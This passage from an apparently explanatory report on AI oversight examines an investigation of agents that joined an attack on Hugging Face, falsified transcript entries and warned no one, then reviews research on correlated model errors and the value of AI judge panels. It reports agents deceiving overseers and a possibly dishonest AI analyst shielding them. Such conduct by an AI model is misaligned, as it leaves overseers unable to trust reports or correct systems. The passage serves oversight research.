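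Neither Sol agent told an outright lie, and the investigators found no specific evidence that either had intentionally played down the deception. A model that has just read millions of words of an agent's reasoning may simply repeat the agent's justifications. But an analyst that wanted to protect the agents could have written the same account. The investigators couldn't tell from the reports alone which explanation was right, and I don't think anyone could.

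### What people checked and what they took on trust

The most useful check looked for missing data. For the first two visits, OpenAI had supplied about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the attack. The investigators drew 100 messages at random and had Sol look for the agents that wrote them. Fifteen concerned the attack, and Sol could find the writers of only three. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and found six. Its larger version of the test put the share found at roughly 30%.

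OpenAI then provided a much fuller set of transcripts for the third visit. This time Sol traced 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages to the exact action that sent them, and found the likely writer of six more. The test was a good way to use an unreliable analyst, because for each success Sol had to point to a place in a transcript that a person could check. Without the test, the report might have rested on less than a third of the relevant activity.

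The findings differ in how much they depend on Sol:

| Finding | Where it came from | What supports it besides Sol's word |
|---|---|---|
| About 700 agents joined the attack | Sol classified all the transcripts | Human spot checks, where possible |
| At least 96 transcripts contained falsified entries | Sol classified the transcripts and followed up | The investigators found further cases it had missed |
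| When each action took place | A program that Sol helped to write | Exact times from OpenAI for 20 actions |
| What the agents wrote in quoted passages | Messages and transcripts | People read the passages, though Sol had selected most of them |
| No agent alerted a person | Sol searched all the transcripts | Little, because a person would have to read everything to confirm it |

Wijk and colleagues spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers and read many of the agents' messages themselves, along with selected parts of many transcripts. Sol had found most of these parts, OpenAI's researchers had pointed out some, and others were chosen at random. For a number of the incidents they describe, Wijk and colleagues could not read enough of the transcript to verify Sol's account.

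Quoted passages are fairly reliable even from a dishonest analyst, because a person can check them against the transcript, though the analyst could still choose unrepresentative ones. Claims that something did *not* happen are the most vulnerable to dishonesty. If Sol had left out an agent's attempt to warn someone, readers could not have detected the omission from its report.

The investigators say they cannot rule out that Sol lied or deliberately misled them, and they aren't confident that they would have noticed. They also worry that reading transcripts full of agents helping each other could have made Sol more likely to do the same. They can't rule out that agents altered the stored messages in an important way, though they think this unlikely. They also can't rule out stronger attempts to deceive people than the few weak ones Sol found.

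The basic account of the attack is much more reliable than these details. Hugging Face disclosed the attack independently and reported cutting off the agents' access on July 13, which matches the transcripts. A deceptive Sol could have misrepresented the agents' motives or hidden some of their actions, but it could hardly have invented the incident.

OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, and it limited the report to thirty word-for-word extracts from the agents' reasoning, so the investigators paraphrased others. They state that, except where they note it, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They took no payment, but they acknowledge that they knew a report like theirs might discourage companies from inviting in outside researchers, and that this affected some of their drafting and editing decisions. They stand by their conclusions. An overseer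 should therefore ask about the incentives of the people in a reporting chain as well as those of the AI systems.

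## Why different AI systems make the same mistakes

The investigators of the Hugging Face attack used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse agents that partly ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, so the analysis may have missed the same things the agents did. Using another company's model helps only if that model makes different mistakes.

Two systems have correlated errors if they make mistakes on the same questions more often than they would if they erred independently. Suppose two AI reviewers each miss 10% of faulty software patches. If their errors are independent, both miss only 1% of the faulty patches. If they always miss the same ones, both miss 10%, and the second reviewer catches nothing that the first missed. A panel with correlated errors is therefore only as reliable as a smaller panel with independent errors.

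### Twenty-seven programs for one task

Software engineers faced this problem decades before language models. In a method called N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, the versions run side by side, and the system uses the majority answer. Some engineers proposed testing such software by running two versions on many inputs and treating any matching outputs as correct.

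Multi-version programming assumes that separately written programs fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They had 27 students at two universities each write a program from the same specification and told them not to discuss it with each other. The program read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 tests before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million more.

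The programs were individually very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on less than 1% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests. If they had failed independently, their individual failure rates imply that this would have happened on only about 126. Eight programs failed at once on two tests.

The joint failures involved programs from both universities, so a shared classroom doesn't explain them. Knight and Leveson also doubt that the specification caused them, because an earlier experiment had already exposed its ambiguities. Some students made the same mistake. For example, the program had to decide whether three points lie on a straight line. One way is to measure the angle at one of the points, which is either 0 or 180 degrees if the points are in line. More than one student forgot one of those two cases.

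About half of the faults occurred in two or more programs. Knight and Leveson suggest that compilers and tests may catch random slips more easily than shared misunderstandings. AI systems that check their work before reporting it could likewise catch random slips more easily, and the mistakes that still reach the overseer would then be the ones that other systems are most likely to share.

### Why raw agreement misleads

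Accurate systems agree mostly because both are right, so how often two systems agree is a poor measure of their shared mistakes. This table shows three invented pairs of models answering four-option questions.

| | 80% accurate, independent | 80% accurate, shared mistakes | 95% accurate, independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 64% | 72% | 90.25% |
| Only one right | 32% | 16% | 9.5% |
| Both wrong, same answer | 1.3% | 8% | 0.08% |
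| Both wrong, different answers | 2.7% | 4% | 0.17% |
| **Raw agreement** | 65% | 80% | 90% |
| **Agreement when both are wrong** | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| **CAPA score** | 0 | 0.42 | 0 |

The 95% models agree most often, although they have no faults in common.

One solution is to look only at questions that both models got wrong and count how often they chose the same wrong answer, as *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) does. With four options, two models that pick wrong answers at random will match a third of the time. The measure is simple, but it ignores how often both models are wrong. The 80%-accurate models with shared mistakes are both wrong on 12% of questions instead of 4%, and this has no effect on their score of 0.67.

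Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, propose a measure that responds to both effects, called Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement or CAPA. It compares the observed agreement with the agreement of two independent models that are equally accurate:

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For models with accuracies a and b and questions with k options, chance agreement is ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)/(k − 1). For two models with 80% accuracy and questions with four options, this is 0.653. An observed agreement of 0.80 gives a score of (0.80 − 0.653)/(1 − 0.653), or 0.42. A score of 0 means the models agree as often as independent models would, and a negative score means they agree less often.

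CAPA can also use the probability a model gives to each option instead of just its top choice. If one model gives "yes" a 51% chance on a yes-or-no question and another gives it 49%, their top choices differ even though the models hardly disagree. When CAPA uses probabilities, observed agreement is the chance that an answer drawn at random from one model's probabilities matches an answer drawn from the other's.

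Both baselines treat all wrong options as equally likely to be chosen. If nearly everyone who misses a question picks the same wrong option, two models can score high on either measure even if they have nothing else in common.

### Models often choose the same wrong answer

Kim and colleagues applied their measure to two public collections of multiple-choice results. One was a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models and 12,032 questions, most of which had ten options. The other was from Helm, a Stanford project, with 71 models and 14,042 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 42% of the time in the Hugging Face collection and 60% of the time in Helm. If they had picked among the wrong answers at random, they would have agreed 13% and 33% of the time. Every pair of models in the Hugging Face collection exceeded the random rate, as did 97.5% of pairs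 in Helm.

Kim and colleagues then estimated how much each characteristic of a pair contributed to its agreement rate. In the Hugging Face data, sharing a developer added 0.066, and sharing an architecture (the basic design of the network) added 0.076. More accurate models also shared more of their wrong answers. In Helm, the agreement rate was about 0.135 higher when both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, while sharing a developer added only 0.022. A company that picks the two most accurate models from different developers may therefore get two that make unusually similar mistakes.

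Two models whose errors are more alike could still be the right choice if they make fewer mistakes in total. In a simulated job market, Kim and colleagues found that firms hired the best applicants most reliably when each used a recent model, even though the recent models' errors were more alike than those of randomly chosen models.

Models from different companies can also make the same mistakes. Google's text-unicorn and palmyra-x-v3, from the company Writer, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between the two models.

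### AI judges overlook mistakes they share

Shared mistakes matter most to an overseer when one model checks another. Kim and colleagues used one model as a judge, grading the others against its answers. They found that this inflated the scores of models less accurate than the judge, because the judge marks a wrong answer as correct whenever it makes the same mistake. Independent errors would not inflate the scores. For example, on questions with four options, a judge that is right 90% of the time would give an independent model with 50% accuracy a score of about 47%.

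In a more realistic test by Goel and colleagues, nine models judged whether written answers from 39 models were correct, without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B to be correct, compared with 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. But on a multiple-choice version of the questions, Llama-3.1-70B was more accurate, scoring 51% to Qwen2.5-7B's 41%.

All nine judges gave higher scores to models with a higher CAPA similarity to themselves, including models from outside the judge's own family. After Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, the correlation between similarity and score still ranged from 0.35 to 0.65. They acknowledge that this doesn't show that similarity causes the higher scores. Showing that would require making a model less similar to the judge without making it worse. The correlation is still a good reason not to let a model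 closely related to the subagent check the billing patch.

They also sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in the same group from different developers. More accurate models had higher CAPA scores, which means their mistakes overlapped more than their accuracy alone would explain. If this continues, AI checkers will become less independent just as people find it harder to spot the errors themselves.

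Part of this trend could come from faulty tests. Bradley (2024), in *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, examined 37 models on MMLU-Pro, one of the two tests behind the trend. On each of seven questions, at least 36 of the models gave the same "wrong" answer. In six of the seven, the answer key was wrong or more than one option was correct. As models improve, such questions will make up a larger share of their apparent mistakes, and good models will agree on them. But Bradley considers these cases exceptional, and models also tended to share wrong answers on questions with sound keys. Bad answer keys therefore probably explain only part of the overlap.

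### Predicting which models will fail together

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, deal with tempting answers more carefully. They studied 38 models, including GPT-5.6, on ten tests. They object that CAPA counts agreement on right answers as well as wrong ones. Their own measure is how often two models give the same wrong answer, out of the cases where at least one of them is wrong. To set the chance level for each pair, they used the other 36 models to estimate how tempting particular wrong answers are to models in general.

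Tieman and Markou then looked for something that would predict these shared failures. Each model answered each of 100 open-ended prompts, such as requests for creative writing, about 50 times. They used a file-compression program to compare the answers of each pair of models, because compressing two texts together saves a lot of space if they contain the same patterns. They also compressed scrambled versions of the texts to remove the part of the result that came only from the mix of characters.

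Pairs of models with less similar patterns shared fewer failures. Shared failures exceeded chance by an average of 0.167 among the most similar pairs and 0.086 among the least similar. Differences in the meaning of the models' answers had almost no relationship with shared failure, since the average excess was 0.141 at one extreme and 0.139 at the other. So two models can write answers that differ in meaning and still be likely to fail together.

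The relationship is weak, however. Tieman and Markou found a rank correlation of −0.22 after allowing for accuracy and similarity in meaning. Before they corrected for the mix of characters, the compression measure showed a slight relationship in the opposite direction. They haven't tested whether choosing models with different patterns makes a panel more reliable.

Even the least similar pairs of models failed together more often than chance, so popular wrong answers don't seem to explain everything. Some of the remaining excess may come from difficult questions, because the chance level is based on each model's overall error rate and doesn't account for both models being more likely to fail on hard questions.

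### Forecasts that miss together

The highest correlations come from forecasting, but they are also the easiest to misread. For *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of each of 568 events that people had already forecast on the website Metaculus. Spiro calculated each error by subtracting the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't) from the forecast. The correlation between errors was 0.82 for GPT-4o and Claude, and 0.75 and 0.74 for the other two pairs. The results were similar after excluding questions whose outcomes the models had probably seen in training. Spiro concludes that the three models work like a single oracle with some noise.

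Forecasters' errors can be correlated even when no one has made a mistake, because each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for everyone. Suppose two people forecast coin tosses and both correctly give heads a 50% chance every time. Their errors are both −0.5 when the coin lands heads and +0.5 when it lands tails, so the correlation is 1.

Bad forecasters show the same effect. If two people each pick 20% or 80% at random before every toss, without knowing the other's pick, their errors still have a correlation of 0.74, as high as the figure for Claude and Gemini. A high correlation between forecast errors therefore doesn't by itself show that two forecasters think alike.

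Spiro's models probably do share some real errors. All three overestimated how often events would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. A rough calculation also suggests that outcomes don't explain the whole correlation between the models' errors. The average squared error was 0.183 for GPT-4o and 0.161 for Claude, but only 0.084 for the Metaculus community. If nobody could have avoided the community's error, and the rest of each model's error was independent, the correlation between GPT-4o's and Claude's errors would be about 0.5 instead of 0.82. The difference could come from shared faults, or from information that the human forecasters had and neither model did.

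Spiro notes that human forecasters' errors typically have correlations of only 0.1–0.3, but that range comes from earlier research. A fair comparison would need individual people's forecasts for the same 568 questions. In a third dataset in Kim and colleagues' study, models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and the correlation between their errors was about 0.65. But each error was measured against a human rating, so one eccentric rating would make all the models look wrong in the same direction.

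Spiro also examined whether people had started to copy the models' errors. On 179 questions that were open when ChatGPT launched in November 2022, the Metaculus community's forecasts later moved slightly towards the models' forecasts. This shift was no longer statistically significant once Spiro controlled for the community's movement towards the true outcome. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an influence as small as the one it estimated, so the models may still have influenced people. Metaculus users are also unusually skilled and may rely on AI less than most people.

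The last part of the study found that, before ChatGPT, people and models overestimated most on largely the same topics, with a correlation of 0.87. Afterwards the correlation was −0.28. Spiro infers that the models learned existing human biases from their training text. This is plausible, but the comparison covers only five topics, and a change this large could easily be chance. The similarity could also come from the outcomes, since both people and models would look too optimistic about technology if unusually few of the predicted technology events happened.

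### What causes the shared mistakes

**Shared training text** is the most obvious explanation. Developers train their models on much of the same public internet, so the models may learn the same errors. Testing this properly would mean training large models on different text while keeping everything else the same, which is expensive. *No One Representation to Rule Them All* (2021) compared older classification models, with differences ranging from a new random starting point to a different dataset, and found that their errors overlapped less as their training methods diverged. But the models with the least overlap tended to differ in both their dataset and their training framework, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the data.

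Training models on different text might not do much to prevent shared mistakes. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) argues that language models go through similar phases as they learn to predict words, even when trained on different datasets. But the study concerns word probabilities, and two models could go through similar phases and still make different mistakes.

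The effect of **shared architecture** is easier to test on small models. *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (2025) trained several kinds of model on the same housing data and found that similar kinds made similar errors. It also trained eight models of one kind, each missing a different piece of information about the houses, to see how shared inputs affect errors. Such experiments can separate the effects of architecture from those of data, but a model that predicts house prices is very different from a language model.

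For language models, the evidence linking architecture to shared mistakes is only correlational. The models that Kim and colleagues classed as having the same architecture may also have been trained on similar text. Goel and colleagues' preliminary analysis suggests that switching to Mamba, an alternative to the usual transformer design, may not be enough to make mistakes more diverse.

**Training one model on another's output** could directly pass on the other model's mistakes. Goel and colleagues compared models from different developers partly to avoid this, but a developer can also train on a competitor's output.

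They also trained larger "student" models on the answers of smaller "supervisors" and, for comparison, trained the same students on correct answers. Where the supervisor was right and the comparison model was wrong, the student was right 42% of the time, so it had apparently learned something from the supervisor. Where the supervisor was wrong and the comparison model was right, the student was right 72% of the time, so it did not copy most of those mistakes. They did not measure whether this training made the student's and supervisor's errors more alike overall.

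**Similar fine-tuning** may also be a cause. Fine-tuning is the further training that makes a useful assistant out of a model that has only learned to predict text. Goel and colleagues found that similarity increased with capability more strongly among fine-tuned models, but this is again only an association.

*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) comes closer to isolating the cause. It fine-tuned each of two pretrained models separately on its own instruction data and on the other's, then compared the resulting versions on 32 cognitive biases. Versions with the same instruction data should have similar biases if fine-tuning created them, while versions of the same pretrained model should be more alike if the biases came from earlier training. The conclusion was that pretraining creates the biases and fine-tuning modifies them. This suggests that switching to a model with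 different fine-tuning may not remove a shared bias. But a pretrained model combines particular training text with a particular architecture, so the experiment doesn't show which was responsible.

**Questions with a tempting wrong answer** can lead even unrelated systems to make the same mistake. Sometimes the temptation has little to do with the subject. Bradley gave GPT-4o nine reading questions without the passages they referred to, and on three of them it chose the same wrong answer more than 99% of the time. When Bradley also removed the questions and left only the answers, it often still had a strong favourite. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, found that the largest shared pattern among 24 models, apart from overall skill, was a preference for particular answer letters, though that pattern depended on one small model. Such habits can affect scores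 on multiple-choice tests but have little bearing on the written reports an overseer reads.

A recent repeat of Knight and Leveson's experiment avoids that problem because the systems had to write whole programs. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the original missile specification to five coding-agent systems running 23 models between them. Each combination wrote the program in Python, Rust and Pascal, and 48 of the 69 attempts passed the initial tests. In a million further tests, two or more programs failed together on 429, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently.

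Most of the joint failures came from one geometry mistake. The program had to decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many versions calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but a smaller circle sometimes contains them. If the points are nearly in a line, for example, the circle through all three is very large, while the smallest circle that contains them is only about as wide as the distance between the outer two.

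Using a different agent or programming language gave little protection against shared mistakes. Ron and colleagues compared 158 pairs of programs from different agent systems in which both programs had failed at least once. In 87 of these pairs, both programs failed exactly the same tests. The same was true of 34 of the 52 pairs from the same system. The mistake was avoidable, however, because none of the 11 programs from OpenAI's Codex that passed the initial tests failed later.

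The agents shared a specification, but their models had probably also learned from much of the same code, so this experiment can't fully separate the effect of the task from that of the training. Knight and Leveson's students had no such training and still made the same mistakes as one another, which suggests that a difficult task alone can cause shared mistakes. Majority voting among three agent-written programs still reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. But when at least two of the three contained the circle mistake, the wrong answer won the vote. Specifying which circle to calculate might have helped those groups more than another vote.

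## What agreement among several AI systems is worth

AI systems often make the same mistakes, so when several of them report the same thing, an overseer has to decide how much the extra reports add. Their agreement could be very strong evidence or no better than one system's report, and the reports may look identical in both cases.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The classic argument for asking several judges comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician who published it in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* describes his theorem as the first and simplest of a large family. The theorem concerns a group that settles a yes/no question by majority vote, and it has two premises. The competence premise is that every voter has the same probability of being right, and that this probability is above one half. The independence premise is that whether one voter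 is right gives no information about whether another is.

If both premises hold, a larger group is more likely to be right than a smaller one, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as it grows. For an odd number of voters n, the probability that the majority is right is:

P(majority is right) = the sum of C(n, k) pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ over every k greater than n/2

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k voters are right. Suppose three AI systems are each right 90% of the time. The majority is wrong only if at least two of them err, which happens 2.8% of the time, so it is right 97.2% of the time. With nine such systems, the majority is right 99.9% of the time. If 101 voters are each right only 60% of the time, their majority is still right about 98% of the time.

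All three systems answer "yes" with probability 0.9³ if the answer is yes and 0.1³ if it is no, so a unanimous "yes" has a likelihood ratio of 729 and would turn even odds into a 99.9% chance. Each "yes" multiplies the odds by 9 and each "no" divides them by 9, so a two-to-one vote for "yes" multiplies the odds by only 9, the same as a single report.

These figures depend heavily on independence, and two systems that never exchange a message still violate it if they learned the same mistake. In *Jury Theorems*, a handbook chapter with the same title as the encyclopedia entry, Dietrich and Spiekermann argue that independence and competence are in tension. For example, voters often become competent by learning from the same good evidence, and they then also share its errors. Dietrich and Spiekermann reject the conclusion that huge groups are infallible, but they defend the more modest conclusion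 that larger groups are more reliable.

### When a panel shares some of its answers

Suppose each system is still right 90% of the time, but on 30% of questions they all give one shared answer, which is also right 90% of the time. On the other 70% they err independently. The probability that three systems all say "yes" is then:

- 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.9³ = 0.780 if the answer is yes
- 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.1³ = 0.031 if the answer is no

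The likelihood ratio is about 25 instead of 729. Adding more systems makes unanimous agreement weaker:

| Systems that all agree | Likelihood ratio if independent | Likelihood ratio with shared answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 9 |
| 2 | 81 | 22.6 |
| 3 | 729 | 25.4 |
| 5 | 59,049 | 22.8 |
| 9 | About 387 million | 18.0 |
| 50 | About 5 × 10⁴⁷ | 9.1 |

With three systems, 98% of the cases in which all of them are wrong come from the shared questions. These shared errors make up 3% of the total, and adding systems can't reduce them. It also makes the panel less likely to be unanimously right, because at least one system will probably make a mistake on the independent questions. Nine independent systems are all right only 39% of the time. With fifty systems, unanimity almost never occurs except on a shared question, where all fifty are right or wrong together. The ratio of unanimous right answers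 to unanimous wrong ones therefore falls back towards 9.

Majority voting, by contrast, becomes more reliable as the panel grows, as Dietrich and Spiekermann would expect. In this example the majority is right 95.0% of the time with three systems and 96.9% with nine, and its accuracy approaches 97% as more are added. But a manager who waits for all fifty systems to agree gets little more than one system's opinion.

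### Systems that only repeat each other

In 2001 the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how much weight a novice should give to the number of experts on one side of a dispute. He imagined a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. The followers are as reliable as the guru, but a novice who has already heard from the guru gains no further evidence by hearing from them.

Goldman showed this with the likelihood ratio. If X asserts a claim and Y agrees, the ratio for the two together is:

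(ratio for X alone) × P(Y agrees when X is right) / P(Y agrees when X is wrong)

A blind follower always agrees, so the second factor is 1/1. Goldman pointed out that the factor can be 1 even if the follower doesn't always agree. If Y repeats 80% of X's claims whether they are right or wrong, the factor is 0.8/0.8, which is also 1. Y adds evidence only if Y is more likely to agree when X is right than when X is wrong.

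The three summarisers that each read the orchestrator's "tests pass" are in the same position as the followers. Suppose the message had a likelihood ratio of 9 and each summariser repeats 95% of such messages, both correct and wrong. A manager who has already seen the orchestrator's message should ignore all three. A summariser that opened the test log might repeat 95% of correct messages but only 50% of wrong ones. Its agreement would then multiply the ratio by 1.9, raising it from 9 to about 17.

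Extra copies can still help a manager who hasn't seen the original. If a source is right 90% of the time and a relay flips 5% of reports, one relayed "pass" has a likelihood ratio of 6.1. If three such relays read the source separately and all write "pass", the ratio rises to 8.99, because they are very unlikely to have all made the same copying error. But no number of relays can raise it above the source's own ratio of 9, because their agreement can only show that they copied the source correctly, not that the source was right.

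Goldman's formula also explains why the ratio in the shared-answer example starts to fall. If the first three systems are all right, a fourth agrees with them 93% of the time. If they are all wrong, the question is almost certainly a shared one, and the fourth agrees 98% of the time. The fourth system's agreement is therefore slight evidence that the first three are wrong.

When one model gives the same answer several times, the agreement adds little evidence that the answer is right. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) put 99 trivia questions to DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5, then had each model answer every question three more times. DeepSeek got nine questions wrong, and on four of them all three repeats gave the same wrong answer. The same happened on two of Sonnet's eight errors. The numbers are very small,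 but they show that a model can repeat a mistake consistently. Agreement between the repeats was also a worse guide to accuracy than the confidence each model stated with its first answer.

### Nine judges worth about two votes

Real panels fall somewhere between full independence and pure repetition. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured where a panel of nine models from seven companies falls in that range. On the main test, each model judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The answer key was the majority choice of 100 human annotators.

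Kohli calculated the effective number of votes, which is the number of independent judges that would carry the same information as the panel. The formula comes from survey statistics:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, from 0 for no correlation to 1 if they always err on the same items. The formula is based on how much averaging reduces random variation (variance). Averaging k independent votes divides the variance of a single vote by k, whereas averaging k correlated votes divides it only by k/(1 + (k − 1)φ).

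The nine judges' errors had an average correlation (φ) of 0.391, so the panel was worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, independent votes. Five judges would already provide 1.96. If φ stayed the same, adding more judges could never raise the total above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. A judge with unusual errors would lower φ and raise this ceiling. Using judges from different companies did little to lower φ, and each of the three most closely correlated pairs contained judges from two different companies. Telling the judges to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike, which reduced the panel's worth to 1.94 votes.

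All nine judges gave the same answer on 319 items, and they were right on 90.9% of them. Kohli calculates that independent judges of the same quality would have been right on 99.99%. Unanimity was still informative, since the average judge was right only 67.5% of the time. When at least one judge disagreed, the majority was right only 63.1% of the time.

The effective number of votes is an average for the whole panel, and it can overstate what a unanimous verdict is worth. In the shared-answer example, φ is 0.3, so nine systems provide 2.6 effective votes. Agreement between two independent systems would have a likelihood ratio of 81, but agreement among all nine has a ratio of only 18.

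Kohli repeated the experiment on three other tests. The last column of this table is an estimate of how accurate the vote would have been if the judges had kept their individual error rates but erred independently.

| Test | Effective votes | Best single judge | Panel vote | Vote if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs, main set | 2.18 | 71.8% | 72.0% | 94.0% |
| Sentence pairs, another collection | 2.35 | 84.2% | 77.7% | 91.7% |
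| Choosing the likelier of two explanations | 2.48 | 91.2% | 88.7% | 96.3% |
| Choosing the better of two chatbot answers | 1.99 | 95.5% | 92.7% | 99.5% |

On three of the four tests, the panel did clearly worse than its best member. Kohli tried to improve the vote by giving more weight to accurate judges and by estimating each judge's typical errors, but the best stable method closed only 11% of the gap between the vote's actual accuracy and the accuracy it would have had if the judges' errors were independent.

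### How much of this is the test's fault

Many items in Kohli's main test are ambiguous, and a third came from those on which people disagreed most. If 51 annotators chose "neither" and 49 chose "implied", nine judges that all answered "implied" would count as nine correlated errors, although their reading was almost as popular as the official one. Part of the correlation may therefore come from the answer key, much as with forecasts, where every forecaster is scored against the same outcome.

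Kohli estimated that ten human annotators also fall short of independence on this measure, providing between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes. The estimate treated each annotator's answer as a random draw from the 100 answers people had given to the item. The draws could not influence one another, so the shortfall must come from the items, some of which are much harder or more ambiguous than others. The AI judges faced the same items, so they would have provided fewer than nine effective votes even if they had no shared habits.

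But ambiguity doesn't explain most of the gap. On the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were still worth only 2.67 votes. On the chatbot test, whose answer key doesn't come from a crowd of annotators, they were worth 1.99. A more serious limit is that the judges picked from two or three options in every test. The judges, which included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are also no longer among the strongest models.

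### Fifteen models on Colombian law

A newer set of models produced a similar result on questions with clearer answers. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions that legal experts had reviewed. The majority vote was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

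Manrique and colleagues conclude that majority voting doesn't help, which is true for someone who already knows which model is best. But the vote beat the 15 models' average accuracy of 74.6% by almost ten points and did better than 11 of them. A company that had to pick a model without any test results would probably do better with the vote. The vote was also handicapped because it gave the weakest model, which was right 57.7% of the time, the same weight as Gemini.

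They also report that on 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, and take this to mean that the group knows the answers. But each question had four options, and if 15 models guessed at random, at least one would be right 98.7% of the time. The figure therefore gives little reason to think that a better voting rule could recover the missing answers.

### Where agreement works better

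Liu (2026) reports much more encouraging results in *LLMs as a Jury*. Four models from different companies solved each problem without seeing one another's work, and Liu compared their final answers.

| Test | Questions with a unanimous answer | Unanimous answers that were right | All four gave the same wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, mathematics problems | 85% | 99.5% | 0.4% of questions |
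| GPQA, graduate-level science | About 13% | 76.9% | 3.0% of questions |
| MMLU-Pro, general knowledge | About 48% | 70.2% | 14.3% of questions |

In mathematics, a unanimous answer was almost always right. This is partly because the models were good at the problems, since the panel's most common answer was right 95.6% of the time across all the problems. But counting only unanimous answers still cut the error rate from 4.4% to 0.5%.

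The science figure is less reliable. It rests on about 26 unanimous answers, six of them wrong. The panel as a whole got only 37% of these four-option questions right, far below what developers report for models of this generation, so something in the set-up may have lowered the scores.

Liu calls the last column the shared-error floor, because no rule based on agreement can detect these mistakes. They occur when all four models are wrong and choose the same wrong answer. If a model that errs gives the most tempting wrong answer with probability s, four models that err will all give it with probability s⁴, which is 0.8% when s is 0.3 and 66% when s is 0.9. The floor can therefore be close to zero even when the models often fail on the same problems.

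This explains an apparent contradiction between the two studies. Liu found an average error correlation of 0.47 between models from different families, higher than the 0.391 among Kohli's judges. By Kohli's formula, Liu's four models would be worth only about 1.7 votes. But this correlation measures only whether models are wrong on the same problems. If the correct answer is 12 and two models answer 17 and 240, that counts as a correlated error even though the models disagree.

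Asking different models also helped more than asking one model repeatedly. On 30 hard competition problems, the most common of 32 answers from one model was right 43% of the time, while the most common answer from the panel of four was right 70% of the time. When Liu compared panels with the same average accuracy, distinct models still did 12.5 to 16.7 percentage points better than one model sampled repeatedly, so the advantage does not seem to come only from the other models being better at these problems. With only 30 problems, a gap of that size is about four or five answers.

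The approach also worked for short programs. Liu treated two programs as agreeing if they produced the same outputs on a set of test inputs. When the panel's programs all agreed, 95.2% passed further tests, compared with 52.9% when the panel split. Writing short programs is closer to the billing patch than a multiple-choice quiz is, but the circle mistake shared by the missile programs shows that programs can agree and still be wrong.

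### Choosing a better panel

A small panel might do as well as a large one if most of the large panel is redundant. In *Diverse by Reasoning*, Chetlapalli, Liao and colleagues (2026) sorted 25 models into three groups by how they wrote out their reasoning on 350 unrelated questions, then had the most typical model from each group predict future events. The three models cost about a fifth as much as all 25 and scored 0.302 on one forecasting test and 0.810 on the other, compared with 0.296 and 0.800 for the full panel.

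The saving is real, but the improvement is too small to mean much. Each test had 100 questions, so the difference between 0.800 and 0.810 is a single question. Randomly drawn trios with one model from each group did at least as well about one time in six on each test. On the first test, the rule for breaking ties between answers could also change scores by more than the trio's lead. Another way of grouping the models produced a trio that scored 0.830 on the second test but 0.270 on the first.

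Choosing models that were as different as possible worked badly. Chetlapalli and colleagues picked the four least similar models from each group, and these twelve scored 0.272 and 0.780, below the full panel on both tests. A model can be unusual because it is often wrong, in which case its errors outweigh the benefit of its independence. The experiment supports using fewer models but gives only weak evidence for this way of choosing them.

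Past results may be a better basis for combining models. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, collected probability forecasts from 15 models and used 160 questions with known outcomes to set how much weight each model should get. On 94 later questions, the weighted forecasts were more accurate than any single model and than simple averages. This looks more hopeful than Kohli's attempts at weighting, possibly because a probability contains more information than a vote, so a formula fitted to past results can correct for a model that is usually overconfident. But this method needs a record of similar questions with known answers, which an overseer often doesn't have for an agent's work. Douven also found that a prediction market, in which people trade on the outcome, remained much more accurate than the models.

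### What separates the good panels from the bad ones

The value of agreement depends most on how many wrong answers are possible. On a mathematics problem, models that make independent mistakes will usually reach different wrong numbers, so if their answers match, they are probably right. On a yes/no question, any two models that are wrong must give the same answer. Multiple-choice questions fall in between, but a single tempting wrong option can make agreement almost as weak a sign of correctness as it is on a yes/no question, as in the Colombian test.

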